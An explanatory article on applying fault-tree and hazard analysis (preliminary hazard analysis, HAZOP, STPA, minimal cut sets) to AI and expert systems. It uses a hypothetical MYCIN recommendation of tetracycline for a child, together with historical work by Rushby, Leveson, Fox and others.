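# Fault-tree and hazard analysis of AI systems, with knowledge errors as failure modes

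## Why a system that works as designed can still be unsafe

In fault-tree analysis, an analyst puts a harmful event at the top of a diagram and works backwards to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Engineers developed the method in the 1960s to reduce the risk of an accidental launch of the Minuteman missile, and the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson later helped adapt it to program code. Before drawing the tree, analysts do a hazard analysis, in which they list the dangerous states the system could get into and grade each by how much harm it could do. Both analyses are harder for AI systems, because the hardware and code can work exactly as designed and the system can still cause harm if the knowledge it applies is wrong or incomplete.

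MYCIN, a program that researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s to advise physicians on bacterial infections, contained this rule: "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) explains that the antibiotic settles in developing bones and can permanently blacken a child's teeth. The program contained the rule but not this medical reason for it.

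Suppose MYCIN had never been given the age rule. *Details of the Consultation System* (Shortliffe, 1976) prints two other rules that the program would still have. Rule 60 proposes five drugs against bacteroides, a genus of bacteria, each with a numerical weight: clindamycin and chloramphenicol at 0.99, erythromycin at 0.57, tetracycline at 0.28 and carbenicillin at 0.27. Rule 145 excludes clindamycin, erythromycin and three further drugs when the patient has meningitis. A six-year-old arrives with meningitis caused by bacteroides and a recorded allergy to chloramphenicol. Rule 145 and the allergy eliminate three of the five drugs, tetracycline has the highest weight of the remaining two, and the program recommends it. The patient is hypothetical, and the real MYCIN had the age rule and used a separate procedure to select the best drug from its candidates. But an engineer reading the log of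 such a consultation would find no crash and no code that had malfunctioned.

### The parts of a knowledge-based system

MYCIN is a knowledge-based system, or expert system, which means it draws conclusions by applying an explicit store of facts and rules to a case. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, a chapter from the project's own history, divides such a program into two main parts, a knowledge base and an inference engine. MYCIN's knowledge base consists mostly of if-then rules, so it is also called a rule base. The inference engine determines which rules apply and draws their conclusions. The user supplies a description of the new case, which MYCIN stores as triples of an attribute, an object and a value. For example, (AGE BOB 22) records that a patient named Bob is 22.

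Rule 145 shows how the parts work together. MYCIN mostly works backwards, from a question to the data needed to answer it. For example, the question might be whether clindamycin is a possible treatment for the child.

1. The engine finds rule 145, whose conclusion bears on that question, and tests its conditions against the case facts.
2. The first condition is that the drug under consideration is one of five on a list. Clindamycin is on it.
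3. The second condition is that meningitis is among the patient's diagnoses. If the case facts do not yet settle this, it becomes a new question. The engine then tries every rule that concludes anything about the patient's infections, and puts questions to the physician where it needs more data.
4. Once both conditions hold, the rule fires. The engine records that clindamycin is not a potential therapy, with a certainty of 1 on a scale from −1 to +1.

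The age rule would fire in the same way, on a single condition. What happens when a rule does not fire matters more for safety. The engine skips a rule if its condition is false, and Shortliffe notes that it does the same when it cannot establish whether the condition is true. A child whose age was missing from the case facts would therefore get the same advice as if the program had no age rule. The engine works only through the rules it has and holds no separate list of the prohibitions that ought to exist.

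### Hazard, fault and failure

Rushby (1988), in *Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software*, a report that SRI International prepared for NASA, applies the standard vocabulary of safety engineering to AI. A failure is a departure from required behaviour. A fault is a defect in the system that causes a failure under certain conditions. The missing age rule is a fault, and it can have no effect for years if every patient is an adult. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions in its environment. Here the hazard is an on-screen recommendation of tetracycline for a young child, shown to someone who may act on it. Harm follows only if a physician prescribes the drug and the child takes it. Rushby grades a hazard by its severity, which is the worst damage that could result, and by the probability that it leads to an accident. Together, these make up the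 risk.

Failures can also be random or systematic. A random failure comes from wear or chance, as when a memory chip burns out, and engineers can measure its rate by running many chips of the same type and counting the failures. A systematic failure is built into the design and recurs whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic. Rushby points out in a note on backup systems that all software faults are design faults, so redundant programs offer protection only if each is designed and written separately. Identical copies would fail together. The same is true of the missing rule. Ten hospitals that install the program will get the same recommendation for the same child, so the additional copies offer no protection against the error.

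### Reliability and safety

In this vocabulary, reliability is the probability that a program will run without failure for a specified time under specified circumstances. The circumstances matter a good deal. In Rushby's example, a text editor might have a reliability of 0.97 over eight hours when a secretary uses it and 0.83 when a hacker does. Safety concerns accidents, which are unplanned events that cause death, injury, illness, property damage or environmental harm. Reliability depends on whether the system meets its requirements, whereas safety depends on the consequences outside the system.

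Rushby concludes that a system whose required services are specified incorrectly may be unsafe even if it is perfectly reliable. Suppose the hospital had asked for a program that recommends a drug active against the organism and to which the patient has no known allergy. Tetracycline for the six-year-old meets that requirement, so recommending it does not count as a failure, and the program remains perfectly reliable however many children it advises. An unreliable system can also be harmless. An adviser that crashes in half of all consultations may hurt nobody if it shows nothing when it crashes and the physician uses a textbook instead.

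Rushby defines failure by the user's requirements, not by a document, so one could argue that the program did fail, since the hospital's real requirement surely included not damaging children's teeth. But to count failures, an evaluator needs something to compare the output with, and Rushby complains that AI software generally has no requirements or specifications. Almost any output may look reasonable at first, and the error may be discovered only at an autopsy, or when a mechanic strips down the engine. Omitted requirements are the hardest to catch because they contradict nothing else in the specification, and they often go unnoticed in every review until people try the finished system.

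Comparison with human experts, the usual substitute for a specification, does not establish that a system is safe. In one evaluation of MYCIN that Rushby recounts, a panel of experts judged the program's recommendations correct in 65% of cases, while none of the nine people it competed with, who ranged from students to faculty members, scored above 62.5%. This is good evidence that the program was competent by the standards of its field, but the score does not measure how bad the other 35% were, because a harmless second-best drug lowers it as much as a dangerous one. Reliability figures similarly reveal little about the danger of rare errors. Rushby cites data from large IBM systems in which a third of all bugs had a mean time to failure of more than 5,000 years. Repairing those bugs would barely change the reliability figure, even though a bug that rare could still kill someone.

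Rushby proposed writing two standards for what an AI system has to know. The desired competency is how well the system should perform, and it may have to stay vague. The minimum competency is how badly the system is allowed to perform, and it can sometimes be exact. His example is an SRI program that planned how to load army equipment onto transport aircraft, including equipment that crews would drop by parachute. The best loading plan was hard to define, but it was easy to state that the aircraft must stay within its limits of aerodynamic balance at every stage of unloading in flight, and a second, simpler program could check a plan against that limit. A minimum of this sort is close to a safety requirement, because whoever writes it starts from the accident and asks what must never happen. But it covers only the accidents the writer thinks of, so a hospital that had not thought of children's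 teeth would leave them out of the minimum standard too.

### Hardware, code and knowledge

A knowledge-based system can go wrong in three places. Its hardware can fail because of wear or a design flaw. Its code can contain a fault, in the inference engine or in the programs around it. Its knowledge can contain an error, meaning that a rule, fact or association is wrong, or that a necessary one is missing. In *John Fox on AI safety*, Fox, a cognitive scientist who has worked on medical AI since the early 1970s, distinguished code faults from knowledge errors, telling Muehlhauser that AI systems could be programmed incorrectly or that their knowledge could prescribe inappropriate practices. The two problems call for different work. *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, by Fox and Thomson, lists rigorous software engineering to make the platform reliable, and separately lists systematic quality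 control of the medical content and the scientific evidence behind it.

In practice, these faults can be distinguished by where the repair is made. If a memory chip has corrupted the patient's age, a technician replaces the chip. If the engine mishandles "less than", a programmer corrects the engine, which benefits every rule base that runs on it. There can be many of these, since developers often buy the engine ready-made as an expert-system "shell" and add only the rules. If the age rule is missing, someone who knows about tetracycline has to notice, and the programmer may be unable to help.

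The line between code and knowledge is not always sharp. Rushby observes that conventional programs also contain knowledge, but embed it in procedures. In his example of converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, a knowledge-based system could store the relation C = (F − 32) × 5/9 as a declaration and use a reasoning component to solve it in either direction, while a conventional program would need a separate calculation for each direction. If someone typed 23 instead of 32, the mistake would be a knowledge error in the first program and a bug in the second, though both would give the same wrong temperature. In MYCIN, some of what looked like medical knowledge actually controlled the program. Clancey found that the order of the rules, which depended only on when someone had entered them, often determined which question the program asked first, and that the order of conditions within a rule could also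 carry meaning.

An analyst needs to check the engine as well as the rules. Rushby points out that interpreters for Prolog, a programming language based on logic, skip one logical check to run faster and can therefore derive conclusions that do not follow. Even an error-free rule base could then yield a false conclusion. The division into three is still useful for analysing causes, because testing the hardware and verifying the code will not reveal that a rule about children and tetracycline is missing.

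### How the concern arose, 1988 to 1997

People who built expert systems began to discuss these dangers publicly at the end of the 1980s. A one-day seminar in Copenhagen in May 1988 covered safety and risk in the use of expert systems, and Erik Hollnagel edited the resulting volume, *The Reliability of Expert Systems* (1989). According to Ravetz (1990), in *Book reviews*, Hollnagel listed ways in which expert systems can increase the risks they are installed to reduce, and closed with five types of failure. One contributor, J. Robert Taylor, warned that people could manage at most a few hundred rules, which might cover only one or a few components of a large industrial plant. The book also describes what people ask of expert systems: "we want them to do perfectly things that we don't really understand".

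*The Benefits and Risks of Knowledge Based Systems* (Sherman, Sieghart and colleagues, 1989), a British report for a general audience, was published the same year. It is usually known as the Boden report, after Margaret Boden, who chaired the working party. The report made thirteen recommendations, and its gravest warnings were about autonomous systems, especially military ones, that act without intervening human authority. Yet the working party was "pleasantly surprised" to find few dangerous or undesirable applications. Richard Thomas of the University of Leeds, writing in *Book reviews* (Ravetz, Neale and colleagues, 1990), thought this was justified by what was then known, but recalled that asbestos and high-rise flats had once looked harmless too. He wished the report had been able to rule out safety-critical uses altogether.

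*Safe expert systems* (Fox, 1990), an editorial in *The Knowledge Engineering Review*, mentions a BBC programme from the previous year in which practitioners and critics argued over expert systems in medicine, industry and the military. Fox feared catastrophic errors and, worse, catastrophes whose causes nobody could establish afterwards. He asked for systems whose decisions a supervisor could examine and, where practical, override. He also questioned building systems by copying what experts say, because psychologists had found out so much about the biases in expert judgement. The editorial names no actual accident, and there was little record of harm at that point. The case for concern rested on where people proposed to use these systems and on the weaknesses their builders knew about.

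Fox later started a project on Rigorously Engineered Decisions, which sought design principles for AI in safety-critical work, with medicine as the practical focus. In 1997 *The Knowledge Engineering Review* published an issue on safety. In *Guest Editorial*, Robertson (1997) wrote that a quick search of the World Wide Web already turned up knowledge-based systems in applications where a wrong decision could endanger life, including signal monitoring and operator support. He argued that whether such a system creates a safety problem depends on where people deploy it. An occasional inaccuracy may be acceptable in a program that supports an operator but intolerable in one that replaces the operator. He thought the difficulty arose because developers often applied their methods to problems that people themselves understood imperfectly, not because the methods were sloppy. He considered many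 of them at least as rigorous as those of ordinary software engineering.

The question remained relevant after expert systems because a model that learns associations from data can also run without a bug and still act on a wrong association or lack one it needs. Robertson wrote in 1997 that neural networks require a different, statistical kind of safety argument, in particular an estimate of how they handle inputs outside their training data.

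## Identifying the hazards

Analysts must identify a harmful event, called the top event, before they can draw a fault tree with that event at its root and trace its causes. Suppose a hospital's analysts draw two trees for an antibiotic adviser like MYCIN, one starting from "a patient with a serious infection gets no effective drug" and the other from "a patient gets a drug to which they are allergic". Both trees could be flawless and still not show that the adviser lacks a rule about tetracycline and young children, because the drug can turn a child's teeth black even if it cures the infection and the child is not allergic to it.

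Preliminary hazard analysis, HAZOP and STPA are three procedures for identifying hazards, and they are easiest to compare on a single piece of advice. In this example, a program advises hospital physicians to "start treatment" for a bacterial infection and gives a drug, a dose and a starting time. The physician decides whether to follow the advice.

### Preliminary hazard analysis

This is the simplest procedure, and analysts do it first:

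1. They list possible hazards, using checklists, past incidents and brainstorming, and discard suggestions that turn out not to be hazards.
2. They put each hazard in a severity class. A common scale runs from catastrophic through critical and marginal to negligible.
3. They put it in a likelihood band, from "frequent" down to "incredible".
4. They combine the two grades into a risk index, which determines whether the risk is acceptable, intolerable or in between. For risks in between, engineers keep making reductions until the next one would cost far more than it was worth.

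For "start treatment", the list might begin with a drug that has no effect on the patient's meningitis, which is catastrophic because the patient could die. Advice to treat a patient who has no infection might be marginal, since it usually means side effects with no benefit. Tetracycline for a six-year-old is harder to grade because the damage is permanent but not life-threatening, and a team could reasonably argue for either critical or marginal. Each hazard is a candidate for the top of a fault tree, and the grades help the team decide which trees to draw first.

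*The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses* (Pumfrey, 1999) describes a technique called Naked Man, in which analysts first assess the most basic version of the system, without any of its protective functions, and then add the protections back one at a time to find out how much each contributes. For the adviser, that means first grading the hazards as if the physician followed every recommendation. This guards against giving a hazard a low grade because the physician will probably notice the mistake.

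The same scales can be applied to newer systems. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) gives the example of a language model whose biased text harms some groups more than others. Khlaaf rates the severity as "critical", because several people could suffer physical or mental injury, and the likelihood as "occasional", meaning a probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. These grades illustrate the format and do not come from measurements.

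Preliminary hazard analysis works best in fields with a long record of accidents. British Aerospace, for example, keeps lists of the hazards that its engineers have identified or encountered on different types of aircraft. Pumfrey notes that organisations rarely build safety-critical systems in fields where they have no experience, so they usually have some known hazards to start from. AI developers may well have none, because a team that knows a great deal about software can know very little about treating children. The most systematic checklists direct analysts to sources of energy, such as pressure or heat, and to the ways that energy could escape and injure someone. They don't help much with an AI system that shows recommendations on a screen, because a recommendation releases no energy.

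### HAZOP and its guide words

Engineers at the chemical company ICI developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the mid-1960s to check designs for new plants. A HAZOP team has about six people, including the designers, people who will operate the plant and at least one independent expert. The team usually starts from what flows between the parts, whereas most safety techniques start from how parts can break.

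The team selects a pipe and lists the important properties of its contents, such as flow rate, temperature and pressure. It then combines each property with a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "less", to suggest deviations from what the designers intended. For each deviation, the team looks for possible causes and works out the consequences, taking account of any protection already in the design. A deviation with both a plausible cause and a hazardous effect is a safety problem, and the team considers whether a change to the plant would be worth its cost. For the other deviations, it records why the design is acceptable, then moves on to the next pipe. In an example that Pumfrey reproduces, the pipe carries a hydrocarbon from storage to a reactor. "No flow" could mean that the storage tank is empty, in which case the reactor loses its feed and polymer forms in a heat exchanger.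 The team therefore asks for a low-level alarm on a tank further along the line.

With an adviser, the flow is the recommendation that passes from the program to the physician, and its properties are the drug, the dose and the time. Timing matters more in computer systems than in pipes, so analysts add the guide words "early" and "late". A team might produce this table for "start treatment":

| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
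|---|---|---|---|
| No | No advice appears for a patient who needs treatment | No rule covers the organism | The physician takes the silence as reassurance |
| More | The dose is too high | The program reads a weight in pounds as kilograms | The drug poisons the patient |
| Less | The dose is too low | No rule raises the dose for meningitis | The infection persists |
| Other than | The program recommends tetracycline for a six-year-old | The age rule is missing | The child's teeth are permanently blackened |
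| Early | Treatment starts before a nurse takes a blood sample | No rule covers the order of the two | The laboratory may be unable to identify the organism |
| Late | The advice appears hours after it could have helped | A rule waits for a laboratory result | The infection spreads and the patient may die |

HAZOP produces more detail than the preliminary list, and most of the causes in this table are knowledge errors. Pumfrey developed a HAZOP variant for software, called Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design (SHARD), and evaluated it in large case studies and industrial trials.

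"Other than" is the weakest of these guide words. Pumfrey describes it as a catch-all that needs careful interpretation, and for a drug adviser it has to cover every wrong drug for every kind of patient. The team will write the row about the six-year-old only if a member knows what tetracycline does to growing teeth, so the choice of members matters as much as the guide words. The method also defines a deviation as a departure from what the designers intended, so if the hospital's requirements left out the patient's age, tetracycline for the child would not count as a deviation.

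### Accidents in which no part fails

Leveson (2012), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that many accidents happen even though every part does what its specification requires. Her best-known example is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software was supposed to switch the engines off when sensors on the legs detected landing. But the legs also produced brief false signals when they unfolded during the descent. This was expected, but nobody had included it in the software requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut the engines down about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to a component failure accident, in which something breaks.

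The hospital's adviser could cause an accident in the same way. Suppose the patient-records system leaves the allergy field blank until a pharmacist has interviewed the patient, and the adviser takes a blank field to mean no known allergies. Each program meets its specification and passes its tests, but a patient who is allergic to penicillin could still receive it before the interview and have a fatal reaction.

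In failure modes and effects analysis, analysts list how each part can fail and trace the effects. Leveson concludes that this method is unsuitable for safety work, and she considers even fault trees inadequate "if they focus on component failure". Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain in *STPA Handbook* that these methods assume that parts behave the same way separately as they do together and are not affected by feedback loops. Those assumptions were close enough to the truth for electromechanical equipment, but they often don't hold for systems with a lot of software.

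Whether "no part failed" is accurate depends partly on the definition of failure. Leveson judges a part against its specified requirements. By Rushby's broader definition, the lander's software did fail, since nobody wanted the engines off at 40 metres. Leveson's point about method holds under either definition, because an engineer who checked the software against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Her criticism of fault trees is also conditional, since an analyst can include "the adviser takes a blank allergy field to mean no allergy" as a basic event even though nothing has broken. But an analyst who works through a list of parts and asks how each could break is unlikely to think of it.

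### STPA

Leveson and her colleagues built a hazard analysis method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), on this argument. Analysts look for commands that would be dangerous in some situation, rather than for parts that fail. The method has four steps.

Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, such as a patient's death or injury, and then the hazards that could lead to them. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, each describing a state of the whole system. Two examples are "a patient with a serious infection goes without effective treatment" (H-1) and "a patient receives a drug that is harmful at their age or in their condition" (H-2). "The age rule is missing" is a cause, so it would not count as a hazard. The analysts then negate each hazard to get a safety constraint, for example that patients must not receive drugs that are harmful at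 their age.

How analysts word a hazard depends on where they draw the boundary of the system. If the boundary includes only the program, the hazard in the tetracycline case is the recommendation on the screen. If it also includes the physician, the hazard is the child receiving the drug, and the recommendation becomes one of its causes. Leveson and Thomas advise including whatever the designers have some control over.

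In the second step, analysts draw a control diagram that places each controller above what it controls, with arrows pointing down for commands and up for feedback. For the adviser, the top box might be the clinical team that maintains the rules. Below it is the program, which sends "start treatment" to the physician and receives facts about the case. The physician prescribes for the patient and observes symptoms and test results. Each controller also has a process model, its representation of what it controls. In MYCIN, the case facts serve as the process model. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, notes that accidents often occur when the process model is incorrect.

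Drawing the diagram can reveal missing feedback. Damage from tetracycline may not be visible until the child's adult teeth come through, when a dentist sees it. If no arrow runs from the dentist to the team that maintains the rules, the team may never learn of the error. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) finds a similar gap in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a risk classification system. In Dobbe's analysis, the system had no model of how its classifications affected families and no safeguards against harming them.

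The third step is to go through the commands in the diagram and ask when each would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action. For "start treatment", they could produce these entries:

1. A necessary command is missing. The program does not advise treatment when the patient has meningitis and the laboratory result is still pending (H-1).
2. Someone gives a command that causes a hazard. The program advises tetracycline when the patient is six (H-2).
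3. A command comes too early or too late. The program advises treatment only after the infection has spread (H-1).
4. A command stops too soon or continues for too long. A command to start has no duration, so analysts have to apply this type to the treatment that follows. For example, the program advises stopping when the fever falls, although the infection persists (H-1).

Each entry states the circumstances, because "start treatment" is dangerous only in some of them. In the fourth step, analysts work out how each unsafe action could happen. The program might recommend tetracycline for the child because nobody wrote the age rule. Or the rule might exist but never fire because the case facts don't include the child's age. The second scenario leads analysts to require that the program not recommend a drug until it has the patient's age. Analysts also look for cases in which the advice is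 right but physicians don't follow it, perhaps because they have got used to ignoring the program.

Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, includes flawed assumptions and missing design requirements among the causes that the method can help anticipate, and many knowledge errors are of these kinds. Leveson and Thomas also report that STPA found more causes than the older methods in every comparison, though they helped to develop it. But STPA still depends on what the analysts know. They will write the second entry in the list only if they know that a patient's age matters when choosing tetracycline. Analysts can use the four types to look for dangerous circumstances, but they need another source for the medical knowledge.

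### Bounding the task

Analysts could list patients and circumstances indefinitely, so they need a way to limit the search. One way is to constrain the output with a minimum competency requirement, such as the rule that an aircraft must stay balanced while its crew unloads it in flight. Rushby expected such requirements to be easiest to write for programs that search for the best solution to a problem, because checking that a solution is valid may be feasible even when nobody can establish that it is the best.

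Physicians may disagree about the best antibiotic but agree that the program must never exceed a maximum dose or recommend a drug on the patient's allergy list. The hospital could also require every recommendation to stay within the age limits in a standard drug reference. A minimum standard covers only the harms its writer thought of, but the drug reference could cover some that the writer missed. For example, an age limit for tetracycline in the reference would protect children's teeth even if the hospital had never considered that harm.

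The other way is to limit the circumstances in which people use the system. Khlaaf proposes doing this with an operational design domain, a concept from automated driving. It describes the specific conditions in which the designers intend the system to behave properly, and analysts look for hazards relative to those conditions. The hospital might restrict its adviser to adult inpatients whose infections come from one of twenty listed organisms, so that the missing age rule cannot cause harm within that domain.

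However, a physician in a hurry may use the program for a patient outside its domain, such as a six-year-old. Khlaaf therefore wants analysts to examine how a system could leave its domain as well as what it does inside it. For the adviser, the list of hazards should include "the program gives advice on a patient outside its domain", and the program should refuse to advise when the patient's age is missing or below 18.

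Khlaaf argues that the risks of general-purpose models have been intractable to assess because developers have not defined a domain of use and there are too many possible applications. A hospital that uses such a model for one purpose could still define a domain for that purpose. Khlaaf also considers fault trees unsuitable for AI systems, for separate reasons, but an analyst who draws one would benefit from knowing which patients it has to cover.

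### Hazards in cancer treatment

*Prevention, detection and amelioration of adverse events in protocol-based decision support* (Hammond, Harris and colleagues, 1994) is one of the few early accounts to describe a hazard analysis for a real medical adviser in any detail. The team was developing OaSiS, a program to help clinicians follow cancer treatment protocols, as part of the same project on Rigorously Engineered Decisions that Fox had started. A protocol is the detailed plan for a clinical trial. Each one was 30 to 50 pages long, and a clinic might use as many as 40.

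The researchers reviewed safety before they implemented the program. They read many protocols and asked clinical and pharmacy staff what could go wrong. They limited the review to computers that help clinicians apply protocols, and left out the risks to staff who handle the drugs and computers that control radiotherapy machines. Many hazards came from the treatment itself. Chemotherapy suppresses the bone marrow, which can lead to fatal infections or bleeding, and the dose that works best against a tumour is often close to one that threatens the patient's life. Other hazards came from mistakes in giving a drug. Patients had died after receiving the wrong dose of methotrexate or another drug into the fluid around the spinal cord.

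Hammond and colleagues then looked for general patterns in these hazards, so that one rule could cover many drugs. They set out four such rules in detail. One tells the program to recommend measures that prevent a known side effect, such as giving fluids before chemotherapy that causes vomiting. Another produces warnings about treatments that are dangerous if someone carries them out incorrectly. For example, staff must infuse the drug piroxantrone slowly because of the risk of seizures. A third rule covers treatments that make another treatment less effective, as aspirin does with one form of interferon. The fourth covers treatments that make a side effect worse. It advises against adding a treatment to the plan under five conditions, shown here with the researchers' example of the antibiotic gentamicin and the cancer drug cisplatin:

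1. The plan requires cisplatin.
2. Cisplatin has a particular effect, in this case on the kidneys.
3. That effect is potentially hazardous.
4. Gentamicin makes the effect worse or more likely.
5. An alternative to gentamicin exists that does not have the effect.

The fifth condition, which is easy to overlook, means that the rule would not apply to gentamicin if every suitable antibiotic damaged the kidneys, presumably because an untreated infection could be worse. The program applied the third and fourth rules to changes that clinicians made to its recommendations, so the program and the physician could check each other's decisions.

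A general rule saves analysts from having to think of every dangerous pair of drugs separately. But it works only if the program's store of facts includes the fact that gentamicin can damage the kidneys, so a missing fact can leave a danger undetected just as a missing rule would. None of the four rules quite covers giving tetracycline to a young child, because the harm depends on the patient's age, not on a second treatment or a mistake in giving the first. The researchers thought the general wording might let people reuse the rules in other fields, but all their examples came from cancer treatment. OaSiS was only about to begin a preliminary clinical trial, so the paper could not show whether the rules prevented any harm.

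### A hazard analysis guide for AI teams

In *From Silos to Systems* (2024), Rismani, Dobbe and Moon adapted STPA for systems that use machine learning. Their guide is called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They argue that existing methods usually examine one component, such as the training data or the model, and miss hazards that arise when components and people interact.

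Teams that follow the guide use the four steps of STPA, but they can count any violation of something stakeholders value as a loss, not only death, injury and damage. The control diagram can include the people and organisations that develop the system. For each unsafe control action, the team records who or what gives the command, what the command is, how it goes wrong, in which circumstances, and which hazard results. The team then looks for possible causes, such as missing feedback or a mistaken picture of the situation, and writes safety requirements to prevent them. The aim is to connect each harm to someone who can address it. The team repeats the analysis as the system changes, because new hazards can appear after release.

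The guide grew out of case studies of three kinds of system: a linear regression model that warns clinicians of possible sepsis in premature babies, a reinforcement learning system that sets insulin doses without a human in the loop, and a group of image generators that artists use for storyboards. Rismani and colleagues found that the steps of STPA applied to all three but had to be adapted to the type of model. Teams have to consider how well anyone can understand the model's workings, how uncertain its capabilities are and how complex its outputs can be. They also have to deal with disagreement about what counts as harm, because people may not agree about a generated image in the way they agree that an aircraft crash is a loss.

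The researchers did the analyses themselves and chose cases where they could work closely with the developers. For the insulin system, the lead author met with two reinforcement learning researchers every month for eight months. The case studies are therefore good evidence that people with this much time and access can use STPA on AI systems, but weaker evidence that an ordinary development team would find the same hazards.

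## From a harmful event back to its causes

Once analysts have a list of hazards, they pick one as the top event of a fault tree and work out what could cause it. The engineers on the Minuteman missile needed only three trees: one for an inadvertent programmed launch, one for an accidental motor ignition and one for what they called a fault launch. *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) reports that these trees gave a complete overview of a complex system. Three were enough because the engineers started from failure, which is easier to define than success. For example, it is easier to agree that a crash is a failure than to agree on whether an aircraft that flies fast but carries too little is a success.

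Early in the Apollo programme, a calculation gave such a low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back that NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry adopted it sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued the original *Fault Tree Handbook* in 1981.

### Building the tree

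A small hardware example shows how the method works. Suppose a hospital uses an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate, and an alarm that sounds if the rate gets too high. Both depend on one controller, which measures the flow. The top event is "the pump over-delivers and no alarm sounds".

Analysts first look for the immediate causes of the top event, then for the immediate causes of each of those, and so on. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this "think small" and illustrate it with a tap that gives no water. The immediate cause is either that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. A shutoff by the water company is a more remote cause, and an analyst who started there would miss the blocked tap.

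Each step backwards passes through a gate, which shows how the causes combine. An AND gate means that all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. The tree for the pump has one AND gate and two OR gates:

- The pump over-delivers and no alarm sounds (AND)
  - The pump over-delivers (OR)
    - The pump has a fault of its own (P)
    - The controller underestimates the flow (C)
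  - The alarm stays silent (OR)
    - The alarm has a fault of its own (A)
    - The controller underestimates the flow (C)

C appears twice because a controller that underestimates the flow will speed up the pump and also give the alarm a normal reading. C must have the same label in both places; otherwise, the calculation would treat one fault as two separate faults that had to coincide.

When C occurs, the pump is working properly and delivers exactly what the controller commands. Stamatelatos and colleagues call this a command fault, using "fault" more broadly than Rushby does, to mean any unwanted state of a part. They suggest checking whether each part could break in conditions it was designed for, break in conditions it was not designed for, or work properly at the wrong time or in the wrong place. The last is the easiest to overlook and is the usual way software causes trouble in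 a machine.

When a fault is dangerous only in certain circumstances, analysts show this with an INHIBIT gate, a kind of AND gate in which one input is a condition. A rubber seal, for example, loses its springiness only if the temperature falls below a critical value. Analysts also follow a "no miracles" rule, which forbids them to assume that a lucky breakdown will interrupt the accident. The tube from the pump might clog just as the pump speeds up, but analysts have to assume that it stays clear.

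The causes at the bottom of the tree are basic events, which the analyst does not break down further. Stamatelatos and colleagues recommend stopping at the level with the best failure data, usually that of a major component such as a valve or a pump. In their experience, more trees go too deep than not deep enough. An analyst could divide a valve into more than a hundred parts, but would find little or no data on most of them.

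The tree must still go deep enough to show which parts depend on each other. A hospital might have excellent records of how often its pumps over-deliver and how often its alarms fail to sound. If the analyst stopped at those two basic events, the tree would omit the controller.

Analysts also deliberately leave out causes of the top event that they don't consider realistic. Stamatelatos and colleagues list ground rules for this, which include omitting conditions outside a part's design. Another is to omit human "errors of commission", in which someone does something unforeseen, because the possible actions are almost unlimited. Both omissions would be serious for an AI adviser, because physicians may use it on patients it was not designed for, and one of its main dangers is that it recommends the wrong thing.

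### Minimal cut sets

The next step is to find which combinations of basic events are enough to cause the top event. Any such combination is a cut set, and it is minimal if removing any one event from it would leave too few to cause the top event. Analysts find the minimal cut sets by writing the tree as an equation in Boolean algebra, with + for OR and · for AND. If T is the top event, the pump's tree becomes:

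T = (P + C) · (A + C)

Multiplying out the brackets gives four combinations:

T = P·A + P·C + C·A + C·C

Two rules simplify this. First, C·C is the same as C, because requiring the same event twice adds nothing. Second, P·C and C·A are redundant, because C alone already causes the top event whether or not the pump or the alarm has a fault as well. That leaves:

T = P·A + C

The minimal cut sets are {P, A} and {C}. The controller alone can therefore cause the accident, although the design appeared to need two failures before a patient was in danger. Analysts look for single-event cut sets first because these are often the weak points of a design, and they can be found without probabilities.

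### Probabilities

For two events X and Y, the probability that both occur, as an AND gate requires, is:

Pr(X and Y) = Pr(X) × Pr(Y given X)

If the events are independent, the second term is simply Pr(Y), and the two probabilities can be multiplied. If Y always follows X, the second term is 1 and the AND gate gives no protection at all. For an OR gate, the formula is:

Pr(X or Y) = Pr(X) + Pr(Y) − Pr(X and Y)

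The last term corrects for double-counting the cases in which both events occur. When the probabilities are small, analysts usually drop this term and add the other two, which is called the rare-event approximation. It never underestimates the probability, so any error is on the safe side. For two independent events with a probability of 0.1 each, it gives 0.2 instead of 0.19, and Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it accurate for probabilities below about 0.1. It is poor for common events, giving 1 instead of 0.75 when both probabilities are 0.5.

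To estimate the probability of the top event, analysts multiply the probabilities within each minimal cut set and add up the results. Suppose that, in any one treatment, the pump has a fault of its own with probability 0.001, the alarm with probability 0.01, and the controller with probability 0.00001. If these events are independent:

- {P, A}: 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001
- {C}: 0.00001
- Total: 0.00002, or one treatment in 50,000

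The analyst should simplify the equation before putting in the numbers. Working out each OR gate first would give 0.00101 for the pump and 0.01001 for the alarm, and multiplying them would give about 0.00001, half the correct figure. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only for independent events, and these two are not independent because both include the controller.

### Common causes

Without the controller fault, the probability of an unannounced overdose would be 0.00001. The controller fault doubles this to 0.00002, although it is a hundred times rarer than a pump fault and a thousand times rarer than an alarm fault. This is because it can cause an unannounced overdose on its own, while the other route requires both a pump fault and an alarm fault in the same treatment.

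The controller fault is a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several parts fail together. Common causes limit how much an engineer can gain by improving the parts separately. An alarm ten times as reliable would lower the total only to 0.000011, and even a perfect one would leave it at 0.00001. Giving the alarm its own flow sensor would be a better use of money, because a wrong reading in the controller could no longer silence the alarm.

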